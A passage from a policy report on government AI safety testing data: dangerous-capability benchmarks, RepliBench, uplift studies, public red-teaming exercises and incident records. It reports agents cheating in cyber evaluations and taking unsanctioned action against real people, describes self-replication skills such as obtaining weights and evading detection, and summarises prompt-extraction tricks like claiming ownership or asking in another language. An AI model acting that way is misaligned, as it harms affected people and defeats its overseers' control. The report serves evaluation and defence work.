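Researchers nevertheless kept using the flawed data for years. The organisers of a 1999 machine-learning contest used the 1998 traffic to make a dataset called KDD99. Özgür and Erdem, in *A Review of KDD99 Dataset Usage in Intrusion Detection and Machine Learning*, examined 149 journal articles from 2010 to 2015 and concluded that KDD99 was still the most used dataset in the field. According to the newsletter KDnuggets (2007), researchers kept using the data because they had nothing better. Newer datasets have not entirely solved the problem. Goldschmidt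 and Chudá (2025), in *Network Intrusion Datasets*, find that many remain largely unknown and unanalysed, so researchers cannot tell which ones suit their purpose.

McHugh thought money for pilot studies and data validation might have prevented many of the faults. Any agency that simulates data too private or dangerous to release should budget for comparing the simulated data with real data before it publishes. Mahoney and Chan's crude detector suggests an easy first check, which is to try a method that can't possibly work. If it gets a good score, something is wrong with the test.

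### A university as the warehouse

Somebody also has to store shared data, negotiate licences and answer questions after the original project ends. In language technology, the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC) does this job. DARPA helped set it up in 1992 with seed money, and the University of Pennsylvania hosts it. Members pay a yearly fee and receive the data it releases. Companies pay about ten times as much as universities.

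The consortium became part of a lasting division of labour. According to *Evaluation of Text and Speech Systems* (2007), DARPA funded the work, the LDC distributed the data and NIST designed and ran the tests. The three also produced TREC's early document sets together. A university host can sign contracts with newspapers and broadcasters for copyrighted material, and income from members makes the data less dependent on one agency's budget.

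The fees restrict most of the LDC's collection to those who pay, which is a modest loss if the alternative is a free dataset that nobody maintains. For AI safety, the LDC's model seems best suited to material that is expensive to maintain but safe to share with anyone who signs a licence, such as red-team corpora in many languages. A university would find it much harder to guard dangerous material, and membership fees are a poor way to decide who should see it.

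### What carries over to AI safety

TREC benefited from a stable task. People wanted much the same thing from a search engine in 1999 as in 1992, so researchers could measure progress by running new systems on old queries. Some safety requirements are also stable. For example, a library's chat assistant should keep borrowers' records private whichever model runs it. But attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Both DARPA evaluations found that intrusion detectors were very poor at catching new attacks, and a chatbot that resists last year's attacks may be just as weak against new ones. An agency that tests resistance to attack therefore has to keep paying for new test material.

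Judging was also easy, since most people can decide in under a minute whether an article is about beavers and railways. When TREC moved into genomics, the organisers needed a separate grant from the National Science Foundation to pay expert assessors. The problem is worse for tests of dangerous biological knowledge, because few people are qualified to mark the answers. Many cybersecurity tasks are easier to mark, because a program can check whether the AI agent obtained a hidden file. Pooling might also help with red-teaming. If several teams attack the same model, reviewers could judge only the attempts that each team ranks as most serious, though they would miss any weakness that no team thought to test.

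The third advantage was that the data was harmless. Reading old newspaper articles puts no one at risk, so NIST could let the collections circulate. Where the real data is sensitive, an agency can sometimes find a substitute. NIST's *PETs Testbeds* project, which evaluates privacy-protecting software, uses soybean genomes in place of human ones and publishes them. This exposes no one's medical history, but researchers still have to show that software that works on soybean genomes also works on human ones. If no good substitute exists, the face recognition tests are a better precedent than TREC, because developers can learn their scores without receiving the data.

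TREC's participants also had little to fear from a bad result. Voorhees points out in *TREC*, a presentation on the programme, that NIST is not a regulator, and NIST (2011) calls the research "precompetitive", meaning that it comes before firms compete with products. Teams could therefore explain at the November meeting why their systems had failed. An AI developer whose model fails a safety test may lose customers or attract new rules, and its lawyers will probably advise it to say as little as possible. An agency can publish the scores without the developer's help, but it will find it much harder to recreate the frank discussion that made TREC useful to participants.

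## Which dangerous-capability tests have governments built?

Since 2023, governments have built a fair number of tests for dangerous abilities, mostly in chemistry, biology and hacking. They publish much of the testing software and many of the results, but keep most of the questions private. UK AISI has described the largest collection. US agencies have described less of theirs, and the European Commission has turned to contractors.

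### UK AISI's chemistry and biology questions

By spring 2024, UK AISI had more than 600 private, expert-written questions on chemistry and biology. *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024) describes an early exercise in which the institute tested five language models on them. Some questions covered basic biology, with answers available in textbooks or online.

Two newer private sets, one for biology and one for chemistry, each have more than 280 open-ended questions. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, lists their subjects, including experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of scientific software. Experts with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. The best model's biology score was about 60% higher than the experts', which works out to roughly 61%.

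The human scores are valuable because without a baseline a reader can't tell whether 61% is alarming or weak, and NIST has pointed out that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline. The open-ended format also helps. Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, as Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen acknowledge in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, but they give a much less complete picture of what a model can do. A model that guesses among four options gets a quarter of them right on average, and real users don't supply the options.

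With only 280 questions, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, because the experts could have written different questions. UK AISI normally runs each task ten times per model, which averages out the model's inconsistency but doesn't reduce this error. The gap between 38% and 61% is too large for the error to matter much, but a gap of three points between two models would mean little.

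UK AISI publishes the topics, the human scores and charts of model performance, but withholds the details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. That is a good reason to hide questions about making something dangerous. It is a poor reason to hide questions answered in any biology textbook, which are better withheld to avoid contamination, where models train on the test questions.

### Hacking exercises

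Many of UK AISI's cyber tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a deliberately vulnerable system and find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". In the 2024 exercise, models did about as well on private challenges as on the others UK AISI used, so the institute concluded that the models' scores probably didn't come from leaked solutions. Private tests can therefore help people who never see them judge whether to trust scores on public ones.

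UK AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are computer networks that imitate the target of an attack. One range has nine flags, and a model must carry out a multi-step attack to collect them all. In the 2025 results, models increasingly found the easiest of the first three flags but seldom found the other two, even though the institute scored each flag separately. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*. A range that no model can complete may therefore become too easy for the best models within a year.

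Another laboratory might get different scores even with the right files. In one experiment, UK AISI improved the scaffold around a leading model, and the model's score on the agency's cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. With the improved scaffold, the model also needed to process only about 13% as much text to reach a 25% success rate. Anyone who shares such tasks should therefore also share, or at least report, the scaffold and the computing budget.

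Running these tests also takes a secure laboratory and staff who read the logs. UK AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. In 2026, agents in a routine test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### RepliBench and the bounty

RepliBench is UK AISI's benchmark for the skills an AI system would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 evaluations fall into four groups: obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and keeping access to those machines. One task is to pass a financial service's identity checks, and another is to buy time on a cloud computer.

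UK AISI reports scores for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models had passed 60% by summer 2025. But a high average doesn't mean that a model could copy itself in practice. A model with a 60% chance of passing each of four independent stages would complete all four only 13% of the time. UK AISI found that models were weakest at the later stages. Its tasks are also simpler than the real ones, which would require the model to avoid detection as well.

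UK AISI published a paper on RepliBench in 2025. Other researchers can use it to debate whether the benchmark's 20 evaluations cover the right skills, but they would also need the test environments and scoring code to rerun the evaluations.

UK AISI's catalogue of its work, which runs to October 2026, lists no dataset from the institute's 2024 bounty for outside evaluations. The institute may have added some of the winning tests to its private collection, where the public couldn't use them directly.

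### Inspect is a tool and Inspect Evals is a library

In May 2024, UK AISI announced that it had released Inspect, the software it uses to run tests, and published headline results from its first public exercise the same day. UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024) invites anyone to use Inspect. The software sends questions to a model, lets an agent use tools and scores the results. It contains no secret questions, so the institute could release it with little risk. Within about six months, more than 50 people had contributed to it, including some from leading AI companies and other governments' institutes.

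Most of the tests in Inspect Evals, the open collection that UK AISI launched that November, came from elsewhere. The institute set it up with Arcadia Impact, a British non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Early entries included SWE-bench, on software engineering, and Cybench, on hacking, both created by university researchers. UK AISI and its partners provide versions that run on any model with a single command.

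Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that, before the collection existed, organisations each wrote their own version of the same benchmark, which duplicated work and meant that few people checked the code. Suppose two laboratories run the same 100 hacking tasks, but one stops the agent after 20 steps and the other after 200. They will probably report different scores, and a reader may think one model is better when it only had more steps. A shared version makes such differences in setup easier to spot.

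Inspect Evals improves access to existing tests, but those tests are public, so developers may have trained their models on them. The private chemistry and biology sets contain new data, but almost nobody has access to them. Inspect Cyber, an open framework for building hacking tests, is a sensible compromise because it lets other governments write their own secret challenges without starting from scratch.

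### American tests and their authors

The US government has more of the necessary knowledge than UK AISI, but that knowledge is spread over many agencies. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute formed the TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce to bring them together. The first members included the Department of Defense, the National Institutes of Health, and the Department of Energy with ten of its national laboratories. They agreed to develop new benchmarks and run joint red-teaming exercises on subjects including nuclear security and conventional weapons.

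More than ten agencies were taking part in the taskforce by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, but the announcement doesn't name a finished benchmark. This is weak evidence that none exists, because a weapons laboratory that wrote questions about nuclear devices would be unlikely to publicize them.

The clearest public product of the American effort is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions from CAISSI's partnership with Scale AI. The government chose the subject, and its specialists advised on the scope and categories. Chemists wrote the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Each question is "dual-use", meaning its answer could help with legitimate research or with something harmful.

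Scale AI tested about 30 models, which answered about 50% of the questions correctly on average; the best reached about 67%. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports that models often identified a question as potentially dual-use and then answered it anyway. Refusing every such question would be a mistake, since most people who ask about purifying a chemical are presumably students or chemists. The more worrying result is that refusals had little connection with risk. Sehwag told FedScoop that the researchers had expected more refusals when a question had high risk and low benefit, but did not find this (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

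Scale AI published the findings but withheld the test data. Its head of policy, Max Fenkell, cited contamination as the reason. Scale AI promised assessments within days. That may be possible once a test exists, but DualChem, the first test, appeared 20 months after the partners signed their agreement.

### What the model assessments share

CAISI assesses Chinese models with both public and private tests. Its September 2025 evaluation of several DeepSeek models used 19 benchmarks, including private ones it had built with universities and other federal agencies. Using both kinds makes sense because outsiders can repeat the public tests, and the private ones are harder for a developer to prepare for.

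In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models at hacking. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes results on ExploitBench, which gives a model a known software flaw and measures whether it can build a working attack. The chart shows confidence intervals, so readers can see which gaps between models might be due to chance.

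In a separate study, UK AISI found that two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (which CAISI also assessed in 2026), performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Published results like these are a public good even when the test data is not, because a hospital or bank can use them to judge how soon criminals might have a hacking tool that nobody can switch off.

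An agreement from May 2026 might lead to more sharing. Microsoft and CAISI agreed to develop datasets, frameworks and procedures for testing how AI systems fail or allow misuse. Microsoft calls these "shared" in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* and promises to pass on what it learns. But "shared" could mean that only Microsoft and the government have the data. The announcement gives no release date and doesn't commit to publishing the datasets themselves.

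### The European Union's contractors

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, so the European Commission's AI Office needs a way to check the results. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including building evaluations. It divided the work into six parts, including ones on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and loss of human control over AI.

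That averages about €1.5 million for each part, which is enough to pay for a serious set of questions but probably not to keep replacing them for many years. The Commission's standard service contracts give the EU ownership of what a contractor creates. Under those terms, the AI Office could share its tests with UK AISI or CAISI, which would be much harder if each contractor kept the rights. EU ownership does not require the Commission to publish the tests.

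### Do good answers mean real help?

A model that answers dangerous-capability questions perfectly might still be little use to a novice, who may not know what to ask, may describe a problem wrongly, or may misunderstand a correct answer. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026) recommends asking what any safety test measured and what claims that supports. UK AISI's biology score supports the claim that a model answers certain questions better than people with doctorates, but does not establish that a novice with the model could do the laboratory work.

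An uplift study directly measures how much an AI model helps people with a task. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give both the same task, and let only one group use the model. The other group usually has ordinary internet access, so the comparison shows what the model adds to the tools people already have. Assignment is random because volunteers who choose to use AI may also be more skilled or more determined.

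UK AISI asked non-experts to write a plan for a difficult virology procedure. Those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan compared with those who used the internet alone. If 20 out of 100 people succeeded with the internet alone, the odds would be 20 to 80, and multiplying them by 4.7 would give about 54 successes out of 100, which is 2.7 times as many, not 4.7. The study's confidence interval, from 2.8 to 7.9, would put the number between about 41 and 66, so even the low end would be about double the success rate with the internet alone.

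Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, though. A 2025 study by the research group Active Site found that language models helped novices in a real laboratory less than expected. One explanation was that the novices lacked the manual skill that comes only with practice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another, based on the participants' conversations with the models. The models often gave wrong advice, including the wrong materials and method. Models from 2026 gave better advice, so the original result may be out of date.

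UK AISI is more positive about its own laboratory studies, in which novices with a language model could succeed at hard tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The link between use and success may not be causal, because people who try harder may both ask the model more questions and do better work. Randomly assigning participants to use the model more or less would show whether heavier use itself improves their chances.

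DualChem has a smaller comparison of the same kind. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks alone and about 48% with a language model. The best models scored about 67% by themselves. The comparison is rough, because the participants may have had a weaker model or different questions, but it suggests that the score a model gets by itself can overstate how much it helps people, at least those who are bad at using it.

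Uplift studies are slow and expensive, so UK AISI developed a cheaper substitute called a long-form task. A model writes full instructions for a laboratory procedure, and other models score them from one to ten using guidance from experts. A score below five means the instructions lack something essential. UK AISI then tried some of the instructions in a laboratory to check the scores. A long-form task gives better evidence than a quiz because the model has to plan a whole procedure, but it leaves out the user, who might skip a step or fail to notice a mistake.

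In November 2026, CAISSI published a draft guide to uplift studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), and asked for comments by 22 February. "SI" stands for "super intelligence". Common methods would help, because two studies that recruit different people or allow different amounts of time can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The studies would still need volunteers and laboratories, which account for much of the cost.

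The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues also shows why agencies should preserve the data from such studies. The researchers could use the old conversations, without recruiting the novices again, to find out why the models had failed and ask whether newer models would do better. An agency that pays for an uplift study could require the same records, with the participants' permission, and offer them to approved researchers.

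### How much of this can others use?

Researchers outside government can use Inspect and the tests in Inspect Evals today. They can also read the scores from UK AISI's private test sets, but they cannot run those sets on a new model. Small AI developers are in much the same position unless an agency chooses to test their models. Governments have therefore created a shared toolkit and a useful series of reports for dangerous-capability testing, but not much shared data.

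Some of the secrecy is clearly right, because no one should publish a tested recipe for a weapon. But the agencies could safely release more, including how often expert markers disagreed, how many questions turned out to be wrong, and a few harmless examples from each category. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far biosecurity tests fall short of estimating real danger, and outsiders can judge this better when they know what the questions look like.

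UK AISI could also release its textbook-level biology questions once the best models answer nearly all of them. Contamination would then do little harm, and the expert answers and human scores would still help anyone testing a smaller model or writing a better exam.

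## Do public red-teaming exercises produce reusable data?

Data from a public red-teaming exercise should be easier to share than test questions about weapons, because the organisers can choose harmless subjects and the volunteer attackers can agree to publication in advance. Since 2024, agencies in the United States, Singapore and the United Kingdom have run or supported such exercises. They have described their methods and results in detail but released much less of the underlying data.

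### ARIA 0.1 and its television spoilers

NIST piloted its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme in autumn 2024. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications, all text chatbots, to the pilot, ARIA 0.1. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus et al., 2024) sets out three scenarios, each a harmless proxy for a real risk. In TV Spoilers, a chatbot must discuss a series without revealing anything after a given episode, which stands in for guarding dangerous information. In Meal Planner, the chatbot suggests food for people with allergies or special diets, which stands in for AI that serves some groups worse than others. In Pathfinder, the chatbot offers travel advice and is tested for confident falsehoods.

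A chatbot could break the rules by releasing forbidden information or by withholding permitted information, so one that refused to discuss television at all would fail. This design is sensible whether or not a chatbot's ability to guard spoilers predicts how well it protects other kinds of information.

NIST tested each application in three ways. In model testing, it used a script of 16 prompts across the three scenarios. In one prompt, the user asks about the plot of *Friends* without spoilers beyond season 4, episode 22. In the next, the user asks about Chandler's love interests, which could lead the chatbot to reveal his main romance, which begins at the end of that season. In red teaming, volunteers tried to make the chatbots break the rules. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For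 You*). In field testing, people used the chatbots normally and then filled in a questionnaire.

The three methods rated the same application differently, so an agency that used only one would have missed much of what the others found. NIST (2025) scored risk from 0 to 10, with 10 the highest. One meal planner scored 6.30 in model testing, which used eight scripted questions, but only 3.39 in red teaming by human attackers and 2.80 in field testing. One travel application instead scored higher in red teaming (2.88) than in model testing (0.72).

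NIST combined these scores in what *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) calls a measurement tree. The data points are the leaves, and each higher level summarises the one below. The numbers in the published examples fit a simple rule, which averages the annotators' score with the testers' own where both exist, then takes the worst of the three results. A hospital that cared mainly about ordinary use could recalculate the total with more weight on field testing, but it would need the dialogues to check whether the original judgements were right. Greenberg and colleagues warn that the method is better suited to describing a model than to comparing models until it includes a measure of uncertainty.

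### What happened when NIST calibrated the labels

Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues. Four of them made the 964 annotations that dealt with risk, or about two per dialogue. NIST published two sets of answers on whether the chatbot had violated a guardrail, one from before calibration and one from after. Calibration brings annotators' standards into line with one another, and the training slides in NIST's *ARIA Annotation* place it after annotators have applied the labelling scheme.

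| Did the chatbot violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | 0 |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | 0 |
| Total | 964 | 267 |

Before calibration, about a third of the annotations did not give a yes-or-no answer. Among those that did, 29% recorded a violation, compared with 18% after calibration. The total also fell from 964 to 267, so it is unclear from the counts alone how much of the drop in the violation rate came from annotators changing their minds and how much from a different mix of judgements. Still, someone using the first set would estimate a violation rate for the chatbots about 60% higher than someone using the second.

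Recipes and television plots should be fairly easy to judge, but labels for subtler harms are likely to be less consistent. An agency that releases a red-team corpus should include each annotator's verdict from both rounds, along with the instructions they followed. Researchers could then see which dialogues annotators disagreed on and either exclude them or study them.

Testers' and annotators' responses also produced different risk scores. For the travel application, field testers' answers gave a score of 1.67, while annotators' labels gave 3.06. One plausible reason is that travellers may not notice an invented bus route. For a TV application, the testers' score was higher, at 5.00 against 3.58. The two groups answered different questions, so their scores aren't exactly comparable, but a dataset that recorded only one group's view would be less informative.

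### Did NIST release the dialogues?

In its draft plan of June 2024, NIST promised to share all the data with participating teams. *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters and colleagues, 2024) set out NIST's plan to release anonymised dialogues publicly after each series of tests. But in June 2026, the resource list on NIST's *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI* page had plans, software, slides and a workshop recording, and no dialogue dataset.

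NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* lets the agency publish the anonymised dialogues, the annotators' judgements and the questionnaire answers, so the contract with developers was not the obstacle. A developer that withdraws cannot take back data its chatbot has already produced. Other agencies could copy these terms, because a company's permission is much easier to get before anyone knows how its product will perform.

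The agreement leaves publication to NIST's discretion. A developer that keeps its own logs may release its chatbot's replies but not the testers' prompts, so it can't publish complete conversations either. NIST may also remove material it considers offensive. That is reasonable for a general audience, but the offensive replies may be the most informative ones in a red-teaming dataset, so NIST would do better to keep them in a version with restricted access.

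Others can reuse mostly ARIA's method. NIST published the scripted prompts, the red-teamers' instructions and the questionnaires, and in September 2026 it added a planning manual for similar evaluations. Another agency could run its own version but could not re-examine the original. After a White House-supported exercise at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, the organisers released more than 17,000 conversations, which shows that publication is possible. But the results of a smaller exercise that followed ARIA, held with an unnamed US government partner at the CAMLIS security conference in October 2024, stayed unpublished.

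### Singapore's nine-country challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes digital industries, looked for cultural prejudice in AI models in November and December 2024. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine Asian countries, and another 308 people from seven countries took part online. They tested four code-named models from AI Singapore, Anthropic, Cohere and Meta.

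The experts first held workshops to decide what to test, adapting the categories from a social bias benchmark written for the United States. Indian participants added caste, and Vietnamese participants pointed out that age prejudice in their country is often directed at young people. A translation of the American benchmark would probably have missed both.

IMDA told participants to behave like ordinary users. Its guide advised against asking for a story about women failing at work because they are less capable than men. The guide's better example described a colleague who might soon become pregnant and asked how to tell the boss that she perhaps shouldn't stay. Participants flagged replies they thought were biased and gave a reason, and a trained annotator accepted or rejected each flag. Annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flags from the in-person event and 1,887 of 3,104 from the online one,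 about 60% each time.

IMDA reports that 86% of the successes at the in-person event took only one prompt. But the rules gave three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three, because IMDA wanted short items for a future benchmark. Participants therefore had little reason to try longer conversations, and the 86% figure reflects the scoring rules as much as the models' behavior.

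Regional languages accounted for 69% of the successful attempts and English for 31%. IMDA takes this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that participants' language skills also played a part. Staff linked to IMDA judged the English replies, while each country had its own annotator for the regional language, and acceptance rates varied widely between countries and languages. Stricter marking in English could therefore produce a similar gap even if the models behaved identically in every language. The percentages also leave out failed attempts, so they are not success rates.

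IMDA found annotation the hardest part of the project. In one borderline case, a man from the Indian state of Bihar was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A participant flagged this as regional bias, but many people in India look for a partner from their own region, so IMDA thought it might be wrong to penalise the model. Some annotators would have preferred a sliding scale to a choice between "harmful" and "not harmful".

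Other prompts forced the model to choose, for example by asking which of two groups was more likely to commit a crime. A model that simply picks the first option will look prejudiced against whichever group the participant named first. IMDA suggests asking again with the order reversed. Anyone reusing the data could run this check if the original prompts are available.

IMDA's report includes some of the exchanges, with machine translations and the participants' reasons. IMDA said it would use the data to build benchmarks, which would be more useful to most developers than thousands of raw conversations. But a benchmark contains only what its makers selected, and other researchers would need all the conversations to question that selection.

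The second challenge avoided most of the disputes about marking. It was a capture-the-flag contest in which more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract secret text from simulated applications, so annotators didn't have to judge whether an attempt had succeeded. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and just over an hour to extract data from an application in English. The same application revealed the data immediately when asked in Khmer whether it knew any special words. This single case doesn't show the average difference between the languages. A capture-the-flag contest can't test for prejudice, because a biased reply contains no secret text to find.

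### Paid attackers and 1.8 million attempts

The largest of these exercises took place in March and April 2025, when the security company Gray Swan, with support from UK AISI, offered prizes to people who could make AI agents break their rules, such as those against disclosing private data or making unauthorised purchases. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*).

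About 3% of attempts succeeded, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once within 21 attempts and a 97% chance within 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from their failures, but the researchers found that nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts.

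The researchers built a benchmark called ART from the strongest attacks and ran it on 19 models. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so such a collection is useful to many developers but risky to post online. The benchmark contains only a small part of what participants produced. The failed attempts are also useful because they show which defences worked, and they would be less dangerous to release.

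### Tests for other languages and other laws

Most public safety datasets are only in English, which gives governments elsewhere a reason to fill the gap. Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* describes a joint attempt by the ten-member International Network, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom. The members translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The strength of safeguards and the reliability of the language models that graded the replies both varied with the language and the type of harm. A grader checked against human marks in English therefore needs checking again in each new language.

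Translation lets testers ask roughly the same question everywhere, but it keeps the original writers' view of what is worth asking. Writing new questions takes more work, but the questions fit local life better. In Japan, the publicly funded National Institute of Informatics released AnswerCarefully, a set of 1,800 questions with reference answers, written by hand for Japanese users. In South Korea, a team that included the Telecommunications Technology Association, a standards body, built AssurAI, which has 11,480 text, image, audio and video items organised under 35 risks. Three people labelled each item independently. Both sets are open to outside researchers, so they are closer to a shared public resource than anything ARIA has released.

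China instead makes companies write the test questions. Its national standard for generative AI services, which took effect in November 2025, calls for each provider to keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. Providers also need at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The latter guard against excessive caution, much as ARIA's rule about withheld information does.

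This produces a lot of test material but little sharing. If 100 providers each wrote 2,000 questions, there would be 200,000 in total, many presumably near-duplicates, and a small company could not use a larger one's work. Providers that write their own tests also have a reason to make them easy. Some of the questions would be of limited use in other countries, because the standard's first group of risks concerns violations of "core socialist values", including content that incites people to subvert state power. Many researchers abroad would regard a model that refused such requests as censored rather than safe.

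How to judge even an ordinary question can depend on local law. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, an interview study by Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), one researcher struggled to judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law differed between his home country and the one where he worked. If a shared dataset recorded the jurisdiction behind each label, a user in Canada could keep the prompt and change the label to fit Canadian law.

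### Borrowed definitions and repeated prompts

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, of whom 12 had created their own red-team datasets and 10 had reused existing ones. All had a background in computer science and 15 were doctoral students, so the findings apply more to academic practice than to companies or agencies.

People who reused a dataset generally adopted its definition of harm and seldom questioned it. Some then filtered the data with a commercial moderation tool, which added the vendor's definition. One team's choice, made for its own purposes, can therefore shape many later studies. This gives a public agency reason to document why it included each category and what it left out.

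The interviewees also found faults in well-known datasets. One removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, because he thought the labels were based on a misreading of copyright law. Another said that most of the more than 100 harmful actions listed in BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions, are rewordings of the same few. Such repetition wastes effort and distorts scores. If a model fails all 100 prompts in a test, and 60 of them are versions of a single request, training the model to refuse that request could cut its failure rate from 100% to 40%.

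It was often hard to tell whether an attack had succeeded. A model might refuse at first and then give a harmful answer, or it might give bomb-making instructions that were made up. One interviewee had run a competition with more than two million chats, far too many for people to read. Most teams with that many chats use a language model as the judge, but the interviewees complained that such judges can score the same reply differently on different occasions.

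Nineteen of the 22 worked on single prompts, although several interviewees said that longer conversations can expose weaknesses that one question misses. None had worked with experts outside computer science on red teaming. Singapore's workshops included such experts, and a public agency is well placed to organise similar ones because it can invite linguists and sociologists from several countries and pay for their time.

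### Why attack prompts age

Developers read published attacks too. Suppose users discover that a chatbot will reveal confidential text if they claim to be its owner. The developer can train the model to refuse requests that make this claim, or filter them out. The prompt then stops working on that chatbot and perhaps on later ones. An interviewee told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that no collection of attacks can be representative, because new ones keep appearing.

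If few old attacks succeed, the developer may therefore have repaired the underlying weakness or only blocked the familiar wording. People can check by rewriting the attacks while keeping the same strategy. If 20 of 1,000 old prompts still work but 300 of 1,000 rewritten ones succeed, the weakness is still there.

Old attacks can also seem to stop working when nothing has changed. In Singapore's 2026 challenge, IMDA saw an application protect its data once and reveal it another time in response to the same prompt. If 1,000 prompts each have a 10% chance of working, about 100 will succeed on the first try. If the organisers put only those 100 in a dataset and run them again on the same model, about ten will succeed. Someone comparing the two results would conclude that the model had become 90% safer. Organisers can avoid this mistake by running each attack several times before publication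 and keeping the failures in the dataset.

Other parts of a corpus stay useful longer. A list of the stereotypes that people in Thailand or Indonesia worry about will stay relevant for years, because societies change more slowly than chatbots do. Human labels also remain useful. A reply that was insulting in 2024 is still an example of an insulting reply, and an agency can use such examples to check whether an automated judge agrees with people. The flags that Singapore's annotators rejected would be especially useful for this, because they show where the annotators set the threshold.

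Patterns of failure also persist after particular prompts stop working. IMDA found in 2024 that flattering questions were effective at drawing out stereotypes. For example, asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people led to a biased reply. In 2026, participants extracted secrets by asking an application to repeat its instructions word for word or to play a game. Testers can use these patterns to write new prompts for each new model. An agency with a limited budget should therefore record the strategy behind each attack, as ARIA did by asking red-teamers to describe theirs in their own words in a questionnaire.

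### Protecting the volunteers

NIST treated ARIA's testers as research subjects. Its plans required approval from its Research Protections Office before anyone enrolled. Its contractors had to remove personal information from the dialogues before passing them to NIST, which limits what the agency could leak by accident.

Removing names may not be enough to hide testers' identities. A field tester planning real meals might mention coeliac disease, three children and a kosher kitchen, and one planning a trip might mention a wheelchair and a small home town. Neighbours could recognise someone from such details. ARIA's field testers also had a session in which they could talk about anything.

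The privacy risk is smaller in red teaming, where people can play invented characters. Organisers could give each tester a fictional profile, with details such as allergies and a home town, then delete any real details that testers reveal. This works less well in field testing, which is meant to show how people behave when they ask for things they actually want. For field tests, an agency could publish the labels and scores and let approved researchers read the conversations under supervision.

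Volunteers also need to know what they are agreeing to. In Singapore's challenge, small groups of national experts wrote prompts meant to elicit ugly remarks about religion and ethnicity. Out of context, such a prompt could look like the writer's own opinion, and an agency can't recall a file once others have copied it. Organisers should therefore state on the consent form whether they will publish whole conversations, and let volunteers withdraw theirs until the day of release.

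## Should governments keep the record of AI incidents?

Red-teamers deliberately make AI systems fail in conditions that the organisers choose. Incident records cover failures elsewhere, which an archive must first find out about. It can do so through the news, companies that volunteer the information, or companies that are legally required to report.

### Incidents that reach the news

The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020, draws mostly on press reports. It held more than 1,200 records by the end of 2025. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, counted 233 new incidents in the database for 2024, up from 149 the year before.

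The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software to scan the news and group articles about the same event. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of human rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. In a busy month the monitor finds more incidents and hazards than the AI Incident Database's editors recorded in all of 2024. The software is cheap and covers a lot of news, but it makes mistakes that a careful editor would catch, such as splitting one event into two.

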